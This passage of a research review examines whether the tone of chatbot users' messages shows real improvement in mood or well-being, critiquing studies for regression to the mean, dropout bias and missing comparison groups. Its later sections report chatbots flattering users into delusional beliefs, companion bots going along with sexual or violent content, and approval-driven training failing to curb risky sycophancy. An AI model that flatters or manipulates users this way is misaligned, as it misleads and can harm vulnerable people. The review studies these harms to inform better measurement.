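The slope, b, is how much mood improves for each unit of improvement in tone. The constant, a, is the change in mood when tone stays the same, and it would be negative if part of the usual rise in tone came from users being polite as they end the chat. Suppose b is 0.4 and a is −0.02. An average rise in tone of 0.05 would then correspond to no change in mood, and a rise of 0.30 to an improvement of 0.10.

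With 300 users and ten chats each, researchers could estimate the within-person correlation to within about 0.04, if each chat adds roughly independent information. They would also have to test the same formula on new users, other topics and a new version of the chatbot. If it still worked, a company could use it to estimate changes in average mood from logs. If the formula's a and b varied widely between groups or versions, the company would have to keep asking users how they felt.

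Some users would refuse to take part, and others would leave in frustration without giving the second rating. The company would still have tone scores for people who consented but skipped a rating, and could check whether they sounded worse than those who answered. It could also send a reminder later that day to a random few of those who skipped it, although some of them would have cheered up by then.

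## Whether a rise in tone is caused by the AI

Users' tone would often rise during a conversation even if the chatbot had no effect on them. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares the change in users' tone with the change in similar people who wrote without a chatbot, so how much of the rise the AI causes is unknown. The closest experiments measured mood or distress instead, and in several of them people without a chatbot also improved, though by less.

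### How tone can rise without any effect of the AI

People usually describe a problem before they discuss it, as Anthropic acknowledges in its footnote. A tenant who writes "my landlord kept my whole deposit and I'm furious" may then write "the lease ended on 31 May", and would probably write to a lawyer in the same order.

Many people also close with thanks, often without feeling grateful, as the customer service chats showed.

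Moods also recover with time. Researchers could look for this in logs by comparing ten-minute conversations with two-hour conversations that have the same number of messages. If tone rises more in the slower ones, time probably explains part of the rise, although people who take two hours may also have different problems.

Upset users may leave before they have written enough messages to count. Imagine 1,000 users who all start at −0.5. The chatbot helps half of them, who move up to 0, and annoys the other half, who move down to −1, so the average doesn't change. But if 300 of the annoyed users leave before their sixth message, a study with a six-message minimum includes only 500 pleased users and 200 annoyed ones:

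average at the end = (500 × 0 + 200 × −1) / 700 = −0.29

The study would report a rise of 0.21. The bias can also make the measured rise too small, because some people leave early after getting what they needed. Researchers could compare the last messages of short conversations with messages at the same point in longer ones, but this would show only how the people who left early sounded before they left.

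The log also contains no reaction to the chatbot's last reply. If the tenant asks "so should I just give up?" and the chatbot replies with a lecture about reading contracts, the tenant may close the window in disgust. The tenant's last message is then a question, which a classifier would probably label neutral. A tenant who liked the reply is more likely to write another message, such as "brilliant, thank you". Users' messages are therefore more likely to show a reaction to a good reply than to a bad one.

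### Regression to the mean

*Regression to the mean* is the tendency of cases selected for an extreme score to score nearer the average when measured again. It can produce a rise in tone even when no user has recovered, been polite or left early.

A conversation's score has a lasting part and a passing part. The lasting part is how the user generally sounds in that conversation. The passing part includes a chance choice of words and the classifier's mistakes, and it differs between the start and the end. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from the lasting part. If nothing really changes, and scores vary equally at the start and the end, it equals the correlation between the two. The expected score at the end is then:

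expected end = average + reliability × (start − average)

With an average tone of 0 and a reliability of 0.6, conversations selected because they started at −0.5 should end at:

0 + 0.6 × (−0.5 − 0) = −0.3

Conversations that start with a tone score of −0.5 appear to improve by 0.2 even with no real change in tone. Very low scores are more likely than ordinary ones to reflect an unlucky phrase or a classifier error, so part of the −0.5 is temporary. On average, 0.3 of the 0.5 lasts and the other 0.2 disappears.

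Regression to the mean changes a sample's average tone only if something selects conversations for an unusual start. In an unselected sample, conversations that begin at +0.5 should end at +0.3, and these falls cancel the rises in conversations that begin low. A researcher who studies only conversations with negative openings removes the half that would have fallen. Users can make a similar selection themselves if they open a chat because they feel worse than usual. The classifier's mistakes don't affect that selection, so any regression comes only from users' moods returning towards normal, which may take longer than the conversation lasts.

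Anthropic selected conversations that involved support or advice, regardless of how negative their openings were. People may well seek support or advice on bad days, so some of the rise in tone it found could be users returning to their normal mood, but the logs don't show what was normal for each user.

Averaging several messages reduces the part of the problem that comes from chance wording and classifier errors. If one message has a reliability of 0.6 and the errors in different messages are independent, the average of three has a reliability of:

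(3 × 0.6) / (1 + 2 × 0.6) = 0.82

A group selected for an average starting score of −0.5 should then end at −0.41, a false rise of only 0.09. Averaging doesn't help with a bad mood that affects all three messages, but comparing randomly assigned groups does, because both groups' moods should return towards normal at the same rate.

### Chatting compared with journaling

*Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Heffner, Qin and colleagues, 2025) compared chatbot conversations with journaling and also tracked users' tone from message to message. In the chatbot group, 334 Americans each had three conversations of about five minutes with GPT-4. In the comparison group, 193 people wrote journal entries, spending about a minute on each. The two groups shared twelve topics, including gratitude, a perfect day, guilt, depression and hurt feelings.

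For the depression topic, for example, both groups had to describe a time when they felt very low and explain what had happened. The journal writers then moved on to another topic, while the chatbot users received a reply and continued the conversation. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to be "empathic and therapeutic" and to help people explore their emotions. After every conversation or entry, participants rated how happy they felt at that moment, from 0 (very unhappy) to 100 (very happy).

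People were happier after chatting than after journaling on nine of the twelve topics. The advantage was largest for the topics that left journal writers least happy. Heffner and colleagues ranked the topics from 1 (gratitude) to 12 (hurt feelings) by the journal writers' average happiness. They then fitted a model that adjusted for age, gender, education and symptoms of depression. It implies a difference of:

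chatbot advantage = −2.09 + (1.69 × topic rank)

This comes to about zero for gratitude and 18 points for hurt feelings.

Ranking topics by the journal writers' own scores can cause regression to the mean, because a topic that comes last partly by chance will tend to look better in any other group. The effect should be tiny here, because the topics differed so much in the journal group, compared with the variation among people, that the reliability of their averages was about 0.99.

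### Whether the journal study isolates the chatbot's effect

The researchers randomly assigned topics, but they do not state that they randomly assigned people to chat or journal. Several details suggest that they didn't. They changed the wording of a question about regret for the chatbot group because it had been awkward in the journal version, which suggests that the journal study came first. The two groups also answered different sets of questionnaires at the start, and differed in other ways:

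| | Chatbot group | Journal group |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 334 of 382 | 193 of 200 |
| Women | 43% | 62% |
| Average age | 44.8 | 37.2 |
| Topics per person | 3 | 13 |
| Time on each topic | 4 to 6 minutes | About 1 minute |

Random assignment would produce such a large age difference less than once in a million tries. The exclusions can't explain it either. Even if all 48 people removed from the chatbot group had been 18-year-old women, the original group would still have had an average age of 41 and been only half women.

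The adjustment for age, gender, education and depression accounts for some of these differences, but not for those that nobody measured, such as how much people enjoy trying new technology. Still, a group that was simply happier to begin with should have been happier after every topic, and this group's advantage was concentrated on the painful ones. Non-random assignment is therefore a poor explanation for the main pattern, although it could easily have affected the average difference.

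The difference in time is harder to dismiss. Journal writers rated their happiness after spending about a minute recalling how someone had hurt them. Chatbot users rated theirs after about five minutes, by which time some of the pain may have faded. Such fading would raise ratings most on painful topics and hardly at all on gratitude, which is the pattern Heffner and colleagues found. Journal writers also completed 13 exercises in a row, which may have become tedious. The researchers note that the total time was similar in both groups, but each happiness rating followed a single topic, so the time spent on that topic matters more.

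Participants did not rate their happiness immediately before each topic, so the study cannot show whether it rose. For example, if everyone started at 60, people who discussed hurt feelings with the chatbot finished at 60, and people who wrote about them alone finished at 48, the chatbot would have a 12-point advantage without making anybody happier. It might have kept people from feeling worse while dwelling on a bad memory, which would still be worthwhile, but they would have been just as happy if no researcher had asked about the memory. The ratings therefore cannot support the claim of "increasing happiness" in the study's title.

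Exclusions may also have favoured the chatbot. The researchers removed people who did not finish all three conversations or who gave the same happiness rating every time. They removed 13% of the chatbot group for these reasons, compared with 3.5% of the journal group, where all the exclusions were for identical ratings. The researchers had expected technical problems with the chat website, which may explain most of the unfinished conversations. But anyone who left because the chatbot irritated them would also have been excluded.

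Heffner and colleagues checked whether the groups approached the task differently by comparing journal entries with chatbot users' first messages, written before the chatbot had replied. The two were similar in length and content, and their tone did not differ detectably on any topic. This makes it less likely that one group was trying harder or treating the exercise as a novelty. It is weaker evidence that both groups felt the same, because even a cheerful person will give a sad answer when asked about the worst time in their life.

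### How tone changed during the chats

Separate copies of GPT-4 scored the tone of each message from 0 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). Users' tone rose by about 0.94 points per exchange on negative topics and fell by about 0.37 on positive ones. Of the 14 topics that chatbot users discussed, tone rose between the first and last message on seven, fell on five and did not clearly change on two.

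The task itself would make tone rise on negative topics and fall on positive ones, even if the chatbot's warmth had no effect. A first message about depression has to describe feeling low, and a first message about gratitude has to mention something good. Later messages answer the chatbot's questions, so they can move towards neutral in either case. The rises were steeper than the falls, which could be an effect of the chatbot. But users thanking the chatbot at the end would also make the rises steeper and the falls gentler.

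The study can't use the journal group to test whether the AI caused the rise in tone, because the group's members wrote only one entry per topic. It therefore has a comparison group for happiness but not for the change in tone.

Heffner and colleagues also tested whether each side's tone predicted the tone of the other's next message. A one-point difference in the chatbot's tone predicted a 0.35-point difference in the user's next message, after controlling for the user's own previous tone. The user's tone predicted the chatbot's next message equally well. On negative topics, the chatbot's previous message explained more of the user's tone than the user's own previous message did. The researchers concluded that the chatbot mirrors users while drawing them towards its more positive tone.

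This is plausible, but prediction of this kind can arise without any influence. Some stories are sadder than others, even on the same topic, and both sides' messages reflect the story. Suppose neither side affects the other, and each message's score is the story's tone plus random variation. If the variance is 1 for stories, 1 for the random part of users' messages and 0.5 for the random part of the chatbot's, the best prediction is:

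user's next tone = (0.25 × user's previous tone) + (0.50 × chatbot's previous tone)

Tone here is measured as a difference from the average. The tone of the chatbot's message predicts the tone of the user's next message better than the tone of the user's own previous message does, simply because it reflects more consistently how sad the story is. To show that the chatbot influences users' tone, researchers would have to vary its tone at random and check whether users' tone changes with it.

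Another difficulty is that GPT-4 both wrote the replies and scored the users' messages. A user who picks up the chatbot's phrases, such as "that's a helpful way to look at it", may score highly because the model rates its own style as positive. The researchers cite evidence that such models agree well with human readers, but general agreement would not rule out a bias towards the model's own phrases. A simple way to check for this bias would be to have people and a different model score a sample of the messages. The main result about happiness isn't affected, because participants rated their own happiness.

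### The prediction-error model

Earlier experiments found that people's momentary happiness depends on whether events turn out better or worse than they expected. Heffner and colleagues adapted this idea to language. They treated the tone of a user's message as an outcome, and defined a *sentiment prediction error* as the difference between that tone and an expected one. For the first message, the expected tone is neutral, or 5. For all later messages, it is the tone of the first message. Their model gives different weights to the first message, the average of the middle ones and the last:

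happiness = constant + 2.20 × (first − 5) + 0.55 × (middle − first) + 0.97 × (last − first)

For example, a user's first message might score 2, the middle ones 4 and the last one 6. The prediction errors are −3, +2 and +4, which the model converts to −1.6 points of happiness. A journal writer whose only entry scores 2 has one error of −3, which gives −6.6 points. The model predicts that the chatbot user will be 5 points happier because the later messages partly offset the bad start.

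But the formula can be rearranged:

happiness = another constant + (0.68 × first) + (0.55 × middle) + (0.97 × last)

The two versions make exactly the same predictions, but the second links happiness to more positive messages without involving expectations. The model's fit therefore can't show that prediction errors matter, as opposed to tone itself. The researchers' model predicted happiness slightly better than a version that gave every prediction error the same weight, with a typical error of 23.1 points instead of 24.2. This supports giving different messages different weights, but it doesn't test whether people had expectations. To test that, the researchers would need to ask participants how they expected the conversation to go, or change those expectations at random.

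The model's most striking result is a correlation of 0.47 with the average happiness of journal writers, whose data had played no part in fitting it. A journal entry has no middle or last message, so the prediction reduces to:

happiness = constant + 2.20 × (tone − 5)

The 0.47 is the correlation between the average tone of a person's entries and that person's average happiness, because subtracting 5 and multiplying by 2.20 cannot change a correlation. It is useful evidence that people who write more positively tend to feel happier, though tone accounts for only about 22% of the variation in happiness between people. It doesn't show anything about conversations, because the journal writers had none.

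Heffner and colleagues also used the model to simulate happiness in both groups. The simulations reproduced about two thirds of the extra advantage that chatbot users had on negative topics. Much of the pattern therefore appears in users' own words, but the words can't show whether writing something positive makes people feel better or feeling better makes them write something positive.

### How much people improve without a chatbot

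Trials that assign people at random give a better idea of how much people would improve without the AI. Menzel, Schimpf and Bohné (2026), in *Can AI Help You Get Over Your Breakup?*, randomly assigned 254 adults either to one conversation of about 20 minutes with a chatbot or to questionnaires alone. The chatbot helped people question painful beliefs about the breakup. After seven days, distress had fallen by 9.23 points on a standard questionnaire in the chatbot group and by 3.68 points in the questionnaire-only group. About a month after the conversation, it had fallen by 9.84 and 7.26 points, respectively.

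Without a comparison group, the chatbot would have seemed responsible for the whole improvement. About 40% of it would probably have happened anyway by the seventh day, and nearly three quarters by the end of the month. The comparison group's early improvement is surprising because the breakups had happened 18 months earlier on average, so one more week should have made little difference. People may have volunteered when the breakup was bothering them more than usual, or answered differently the second time they saw the questions. Either would make any treatment look effective in a before-and-after study.

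The chatbot's advantage of 5.56 points at seven days is still substantial. Some of it may come from expectations, because people knew whether they had received help. A third of the participants did not complete the seven-day questionnaire, but the dropout rates were similar in both groups, which makes a large bias less likely.

Other trials found the same kind of improvement without a chatbot. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, people on a waiting list gained 0.16 points on a mindfulness scale within a month, compared with 0.29 for chatbot users. Chatbot users' overall well-being also improved, but not by enough to distinguish them from the waiting list. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), students became less lonely over a semester whether or not they had the AI program, probably because they were getting to know people. Loneliness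 fell faster among those who had the program.

*The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* combined trials in adolescents and young adults. Chatbot users had slightly fewer negative feelings than control groups, by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.53). Positive feelings differed by a negligible 0.03 standard deviations. These results suggest that chatbots can relieve some distress, but give little reason to expect that they make people cheerful.

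People can recover quickly without an AI, even within a single sitting. In *How emotional response styles of generative AI companions shape adaptive emotion regulation* (Wang, 2026), 380 adults recalled a recent upsetting event and then discussed it with a chatbot for three turns. Their negative feelings fell from 4.85 to about 3.2 on a scale from 1 to 7. Later, they read about a different setback and wrote down how they would deal with it, with no AI. Their negative feelings fell again, by 0.99 points in one group and 0.71 in the other.

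The falls without the chatbot were roughly half as large as those with it. The two are not properly comparable, because the second setback was not the participants' own and they had just practised with the chatbot. But the falls without it show that a clear improvement can follow a few minutes of writing even when no AI replies. A group that wrote about the first event without the chatbot would have shown how much the chatbot added.

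### Comparisons with other activities and other chatbots

Venting to a chatbot may help more than writing in a journal. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025), a survey of research, describes a study in which young adults vented either to a chatbot or in a traditional journal. Negative feelings fell more with the chatbot when people were moderately or highly agitated. *AI-assisted venting can boost psychological well-being, study suggests* (Dolan, 2024) reports that venting to a chatbot reduced anger and frustration but not loneliness. If participants had given better ratings just to please the researchers, loneliness should have improved too.

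By contrast, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026) tested apps designed to provide company and found that they did reduce loneliness. Of the other activities compared, only interacting with another person relieved it as much. The results may differ from those of the venting study because the chatbots and tasks were different. Both studies measured feelings, so neither shows how much users' tone would have changed.

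Researchers can also compare chatbots that behave differently, which controls for the effects of time and of writing. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered a model's internal calculations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. The friendlier versions joked, claimed feelings and showed personal interest, while the colder ones were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk briefly with one version every weekday for four weeks, and asked about their mood immediately before and after each conversation.

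The friendlier versions left people 2.53 points more positive than the colder ones (95% confidence interval 1.37 to 3.69), and the effect on mood shrank over the weeks. People were assigned to versions at random, so this is good evidence that a chatbot's manner affects how people feel just after a conversation, though the effect seems small. Everyone talked to some version of the AI, so the difference does not show whether people felt better than they would have without a conversation.

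The nearest equivalent for tone is Ye and colleagues' trial, in which students' tone rose more with a chatbot designed around therapy than with a general one. This is evidence that a chatbot's design can affect expressed tone. The two chatbots may also have led students to end their sessions differently, for example by asking them to describe what had gone well.

Wang mainly compared two styles of reply, assigned at random. One chatbot helped users reinterpret the event and choose a way of coping, and the other offered reassurance and encouraged them to come back. Negative feelings fell by 1.67 points with the first and 1.61 with the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Either both styles helped about equally, or much of the improvement did not depend on what the chatbot wrote.

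The topic of a conversation matters too. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,302 people in Britain to discuss either a personal problem or a hobby with GPT-4o for 20 minutes, and measured their well-being before and after. Well-being changed less favourably in the group that received personal advice, by 0.09 on a combined score. If tone in these conversations moved as it did in Heffner and colleagues' study, it would have risen more in the personal advice group, even though that group had the less favourable change in well-being.

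A comparison group is much less useful when people in effect choose their own group. In *MEM-STRESS*, Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 30 people a stress-management chatbot that used data from a wearable ring, and 30 others a version that remembered only their conversations. Assignment depended partly on which of two flyers people had answered, and one flyer offered the chance to try the ring. Perceived stress fell by 14.2% in the ring group and 3.6% in the other, a difference that was not statistically significant. Even a significant difference could have arisen because the two flyers attracted different kinds of people.

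### An experiment that would isolate the effect on tone

*What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) distinguishes the effect of being assigned to a conversation from the effect of using one system instead of another, and from the effect of a single feature such as rudeness. Researchers easily confuse these. To find out how much of a rise in tone the AI causes, a researcher has to start by measuring the effect of assignment, which requires a comparison group that doesn't talk to an AI.

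The participants should be people who have just opened a chatbot to discuss a personal problem. Assigned conversations may be a poor substitute, as the title of *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) suggests. In that 28-day trial, 43.1% of conversations were about emotional support when researchers told people to discuss personal matters, compared with 9.6% when people could discuss anything. People probably would not have started many of the assigned conversations themselves.

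With users' permission, a company could randomly assign them to one of three groups for the next 20 minutes. One group talks to the chatbot as usual. Another answers fixed questions about the problem in writing and gets no replies. The third does something else. Everyone can use the chatbot afterwards, and anybody who seems to be in danger gets help immediately and leaves the experiment.

All three groups answer the same request before and after the 20 minutes: "Describe in two or three sentences where things stand with this problem." A classifier scores only these answers. Everyone describes the problem both times, so the usual move from complaint to detail can't create a difference between the groups. The second answer isn't addressed to the chatbot, so users have little reason to close politely. It also comes after the chatbot's last reply, so users upset by that reply can show it.

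The results might look like this:

| Group | Tone before | Tone after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0.30 |
| Writing alone | −0.40 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| Waiting | −0.40 | −0.25 | 0.15 |

In this invented example, someone making the usual start-to-end comparison would conclude that the chatbot had raised tone by 0.30. But tone also rose by 0.15 among people who only waited. Of the remaining 0.15, writing about the problem accounts for 0.05 and the chatbot's replies for 0.10. If the researchers had compared the chatbot only with writing, they could not have told whether writing helped people or made them dwell on the problem.

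The researchers should ask everyone for the second answer, including people who close the chat after one reply, and keep them in their assigned group. If many annoyed users still don't answer, the comparison will make the chatbot look better than it is. The scoring model should be different from the one that writes the replies, and people who don't know which group an answer came from should label a sample from each. Otherwise, a classifier that scores the chatbot's own phrases too highly could create a difference between the groups by itself.

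If individual changes in tone have a standard deviation of 0.4, a study with about 1,000 people in each of two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 between them. A large chatbot company could recruit that many people quickly. It could also randomly assign some users a warmer or more challenging version of the chatbot to find out which kind of reply produces the effect.

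## Whether a more positive tone means the user is better off

A chatbot's reply can make a user sound happier without helping them, and useful replies sometimes make users sound less happy. Suppose a man asks about a tight feeling in his chest. One chatbot blames indigestion, and he thanks it with relief. Another tells him to go to hospital at once, and he complains that his evening is ruined. The first reply would get the better tone score, even though the second may save his life if he is having a heart attack.

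Flattery can bring the same kind of relief, and warmth can accompany growing dependence. Expressing grief lowers the tone score. If a widower has sent only brisk questions for months and then describes his wife's last week, his score will drop, even though he may be starting to recover.

These invented cases show that a user's tone can fail to match their welfare. To find out how often this happens, researchers need to measure both in the same people.

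### The 28-day trial

The trial by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab comes close, because it recorded people's conversations and also asked about their lives. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, describe it in full. The 981 participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of three versions:

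- text
- a neutral voice, with instructions to be formal and keep its emotions in check
- an engaging voice, with instructions to be "delightful, spirited, and captivating"

They also randomly assigned one of three kinds of topic, which made nine conditions in all. Some people could discuss anything, some received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, and the rest received a daily non-personal topic, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

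Questionnaires measured four outcomes.

| Outcome | Scale | Example of a question, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1 to 4 | How often do you feel left out? |
| Socialization | 0 to 5 | How many friends have you seen or heard from since last week? |
| Emotional dependence | 1 to 5 | Would losing the chatbot be unbearable? |
| Problematic use | 1 to 5 | Are you losing sleep because of the chatbot? |

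Over the four weeks, people became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less, with both measures falling by about 0.02 points a week. Since everyone used a chatbot, the holidays or the time of year could have caused these changes.

### Results by assigned condition

The table shows how the groups differed at the end, after Fang and colleagues adjusted for starting scores, age, gender and time spent chatting. The first four rows compare randomly assigned conditions, while the last compares people who chose to spend different amounts of time chatting.

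| Comparison | Loneliness | Socialization | Dependence | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice, compared with text | −0.04 | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| Engaging voice, compared with text | −0.03 | +0.03 | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Non-personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.02 | −0.03 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Personal topics, compared with free choice | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.06 | −0.03 |
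| One standard deviation more daily use | +0.03 | −0.05 | +0.11 | +0.04 |

Voice looks better than text here, and Fang and colleagues report its advantages in loneliness, dependence and problematic use as statistically significant. But the adjustment for time is a problem, because the assigned version affected how long people chatted. They averaged 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. At equal times, the table in effect compares a typical voice user with an unusually keen text user. The effect of being assigned to a version should include any effect of the extra time:

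overall difference = adjusted difference + (coefficient for time × difference in time)

The published figures imply that people with the engaging voice chatted for about 0.7 standard deviations longer than people with text. For emotional dependence, this gives:

−0.114 + (0.106 × 0.7) = −0.04

The analysis also seems to have counted every person five times. The results list 981 people but 4,896 degrees of freedom, which is about what five records per person would produce. The correct standard errors would then be about 2.2 (√5) times as large as the published ones. For dependence, the corrected standard error would be about 0.045, so a difference of −0.04 could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that assigning people to the engaging voice made them better or worse off overall.

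The evidence that personal topics had an effect is slightly stronger. By the same rough calculation, people assigned personal topics ended 0.09 points less dependent than people who chose their own topics, a difference of about twice the standard error. But the table contains 16 comparisons between assigned conditions, and about one of them would show a difference this large, relative to its standard error, by chance.

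Dropout adds further doubt because 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled completed the trial and met its rules, and the kinds of people lost may have differed between conditions. The researchers also measured starting levels of dependence and problematic use after participants had chatted for a week, so the comparisons leave out any effect of that first week.

### Results by time spent

After adjustment for starting scores, people who chatted more were lonelier, less sociable and more dependent at the end of the trial, and had more problematic use. These links remain significant with the larger standard errors, but they are correlations, because participants chose whether to chat for longer than the daily minimum.

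Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the start tended to use the chatbot slightly more (a correlation of −0.09). People who used it more tended to lose social contact over the month (−0.22), although time spent accounted for only about 5% of the variation in that change. These links are hard to interpret because chatbot use may have replaced time with friends, or people who were already losing touch with friends may have had more free time to use it. Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly capping some people's daily use.

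In the trial, software rated the chatbot's engaging voice as more positive than its neutral voice, in both words and sound. Among the heaviest tenth of users, the most common condition was the engaging voice with a free choice of topic. If long use harms people, a cheerful chatbot could harm them by being pleasant enough that they use it longer. The trial doesn't establish this, since the engaging voice had no clear overall effect on the outcomes.

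### Emotional cues and the four outcomes

Phang and colleagues ran their classifiers for emotional cues on the trial's 31,857 conversations. People assigned personal topics showed more cues than the other groups, and so did the chatbot when it replied to them. But they ended the trial no more dependent than people who chose their own topics, and perhaps less so. Someone using the cues to guess which group was becoming dependent would probably have picked the wrong one.

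Heavier users showed more cues and reported more dependence. People who were lonelier or less sociable at the start also showed more cues. The cues may therefore reflect what people were like before the trial more than what happened to them during it.

This matters for any claim that tone or cues predict later well-being. Loneliness changed so little in four weeks that the starting and final scores had a correlation of roughly 0.87. Suppose a cue has a correlation of 0.20 with loneliness at the start. It will then have a correlation of about 0.17 with loneliness at the end, even if it contains no information about who will become lonelier. A fair test has to include the starting score:

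later loneliness = a + (b × starting loneliness) + (c × tone)

If c is close to zero, tone adds almost nothing to what a questionnaire on the first day would show. The trial's data are enough for this test, since they include messages, daily mood ratings and weekly questionnaires from the same people. The data could also show whether the people whose mood rose most after each session were less lonely a month later.

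### Affection and delusions

The most serious known harms have occurred in conversations full of affection and praise. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages between chatbots and 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm. Many came from a support group. All showed signs of delusional thinking, such as believing they had discovered faster-than-light travel, and one died by suicide.

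A language model labelled the messages for 28 kinds of behaviour. It agreed moderately with human readers on a sample (Cohen's kappa of 0.57), but much less on some labels. Chatbots flattered or affirmed the user in more than 70% of their messages and attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. Every user expressed friendship or romantic interest. One called the chatbot "the best mental lab partner a monkey could ask for", which any tone classifier should score as positive.

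When either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages at a similar point. Romance may have kept people talking, or people may have become romantic because they were already absorbed in the conversation.

Moore and colleagues did not score tone, so the users' average tone is unknown. Some messages in the logs expressed despair, including 69 with thoughts of suicide or self-harm. These would barely change an average over so many messages, so a researcher looking for signs of danger would have to check the lowest scores.

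The study has no comparison group, so it can't show how risky affectionate conversations are. Suppose one in 10,000 users develops a delusion, and all the users who do write affectionately, along with 5% of other users. Then only about one in 500 affectionate users would be delusional. The logs do show, however, that warm messages don't prove a user is safe.

A chatbot's agreement alone might be enough to create a false belief. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) presents a formal model in which a chatbot's bias towards agreeing can mislead even a perfectly rational user. In a simpler, invented example, a user thinks a home-made theory of gravity has a 1% chance of being right, and believes that the chatbot endorses 90% of correct theories and 30% of wrong ones. Each endorsement then triples the odds, so five endorsements raise the 1% to 71% if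 the user treats them as independent. If the chatbot in fact endorses every theory, the user has learned nothing about this one, but will probably sound more excited after each endorsement.

### Emotional mirroring in companion chats

Chatbots may also mirror a user's emotions. *Illusions of Intimacy* examined this in more than 30,000 conversations with companion chatbots such as Replika, taken from screenshots that users posted on Reddit in 2022 and 2023. A classifier scored each message from 0 to 1 for each of eight emotions. For each one-point increase in the joy score of a user's message, the joy score of the chatbot's reply was 0.33 points higher. The increase was 0.17 for sadness and 0.11 for anger.

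Part of the evidence for mirroring is weak. One test found that the similarity between users' and chatbots' emotions was above zero, but its measure can't fall below zero when all the scores are positive. A better test found that users and chatbots in real conversations followed each other's emotions more closely than randomly matched pairs did. A habit of sounding cheerful with everyone would not explain that difference. Heffner and colleagues found a similar link between users' tone and GPT-4's.

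Matching someone's emotion can comfort them, and friends do it too. But a chatbot that matches whatever it receives may also encourage things that a friend would question. When users introduced sexual or violent content, the companion chatbots went along with it about 60% to 70% of the time, and they rarely refused. Both sides could sound pleased throughout such an exchange.

The study did not measure anyone's well-being, so it can't show whether mirroring helps or harms people. The screenshots are also short, typically five turns, and people tend to post the strangest parts of their chats.

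### How users rated conversations flagged as risky

User approval is not the same as tone, but both probably miss some of the same harms. Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025 for ones that could leave a user with false beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with Claude's, or lead the user to act against their own values.

To learn users' opinions, the researchers used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had rated thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds received a larger share of thumbs up than average.

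Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the harm had happened. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. In the summaries of such cases, users thank Claude for opening their eyes, and some go on to end relationships or confront supposed conspirators. Approval was well below average when users had acted against their values, for example by sending a partner a message Claude had written that didn't sound like their own. The method partly produces this difference, because the classifier counted expressions of regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values. Still, it fits the simple explanation that people give good ratings to harmful conversations until they notice the harm.

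The ratings have other limits. Most people never rate a conversation, and a conversation flagged for risk did not necessarily harm anyone. The researchers also didn't know how the same users would have rated a more cautious reply. A user who asks "am I right to leave him?" may prefer a firm yes to a list of questions, but might still have been satisfied with the questions.

The finding is more worrying if companies train their models to earn approval. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to tempt Claude into risky answers. Choosing the replies it scored highest did not reduce the share of risky ones or substantially increase it. A company that instead rewarded its model when users ended chats cheerfully would have even less reason to expect training to discourage flattery.

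### Why short-term mood still matters

A better mood still has value. A few calm hours at night are good for a frightened person, even if no effect shows up on a questionnaire a year later.

Most conversations also don't appear to do the user hidden harm. Sharma and colleagues found a moderate or severe risk in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, the category with the highest rate, and in fewer than 1% of those about software. When a user cheers up during an ordinary conversation, the most likely explanation is that something went well.

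A fall in tone may be more informative than a rise, because people often write "thank you" out of politeness but rarely write "I can't do this any more" for that reason. A company could compare each user's messages with that user's usual tone and look more closely when someone sounds much worse for several weeks. Phang and colleagues consider emotional cues potentially useful signals of well-being, partly because the cues matched users' survey answers. In the Claude study, conversations in which the user seemed vulnerable were more likely to show signs of actual harm.

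A falling tone can come too late to serve as an early warning, though, since a user who regrets a break-up message has already sent it. It can also fail to appear, since someone who feels chosen for a cosmic mission may sound elated. Sharma and colleagues found that in most conversations with a risk of false beliefs, the risk grew as the conversation went on. A warning system would therefore work better if it tracked what users believe and how long they spend chatting, and also their tone.

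### What a year-long study could show

Researchers need to follow the same people for much longer than a month to learn whether tone predicts later well-being. A chatbot company could invite a random sample of users to share their full chat histories for a year and answer a short monthly questionnaire about loneliness, friendships, sleep, work and money. *Illusions of Intimacy* recommends using complete histories that users volunteer instead of sensational excerpts. The company should keep surveying people who stop using the chatbot, since they may have left because they were in despair or because their lives improved.

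The analysis should separate how a person usually sounds from how their tone changes:

later well-being = a + (b × starting well-being) + (c × usual tone) + (d × change in tone)

A clear positive value for d would mean that people whose tone improves tend to do better later than others who started from the same point. That would support using falling tone as a warning. If c were positive but d were close to zero, tone could help identify people likely to struggle, but changes in tone would mean little.

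Such a study would have to be large. If the correlation between tone and the later score is only 0.05 after accounting for the starting score, researchers need about 3,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. At the 28-day trial's completion rate, they would have to recruit about 8,000. Even then, a harm that affects one user in 1,000 would appear in only about three of the people who finished.

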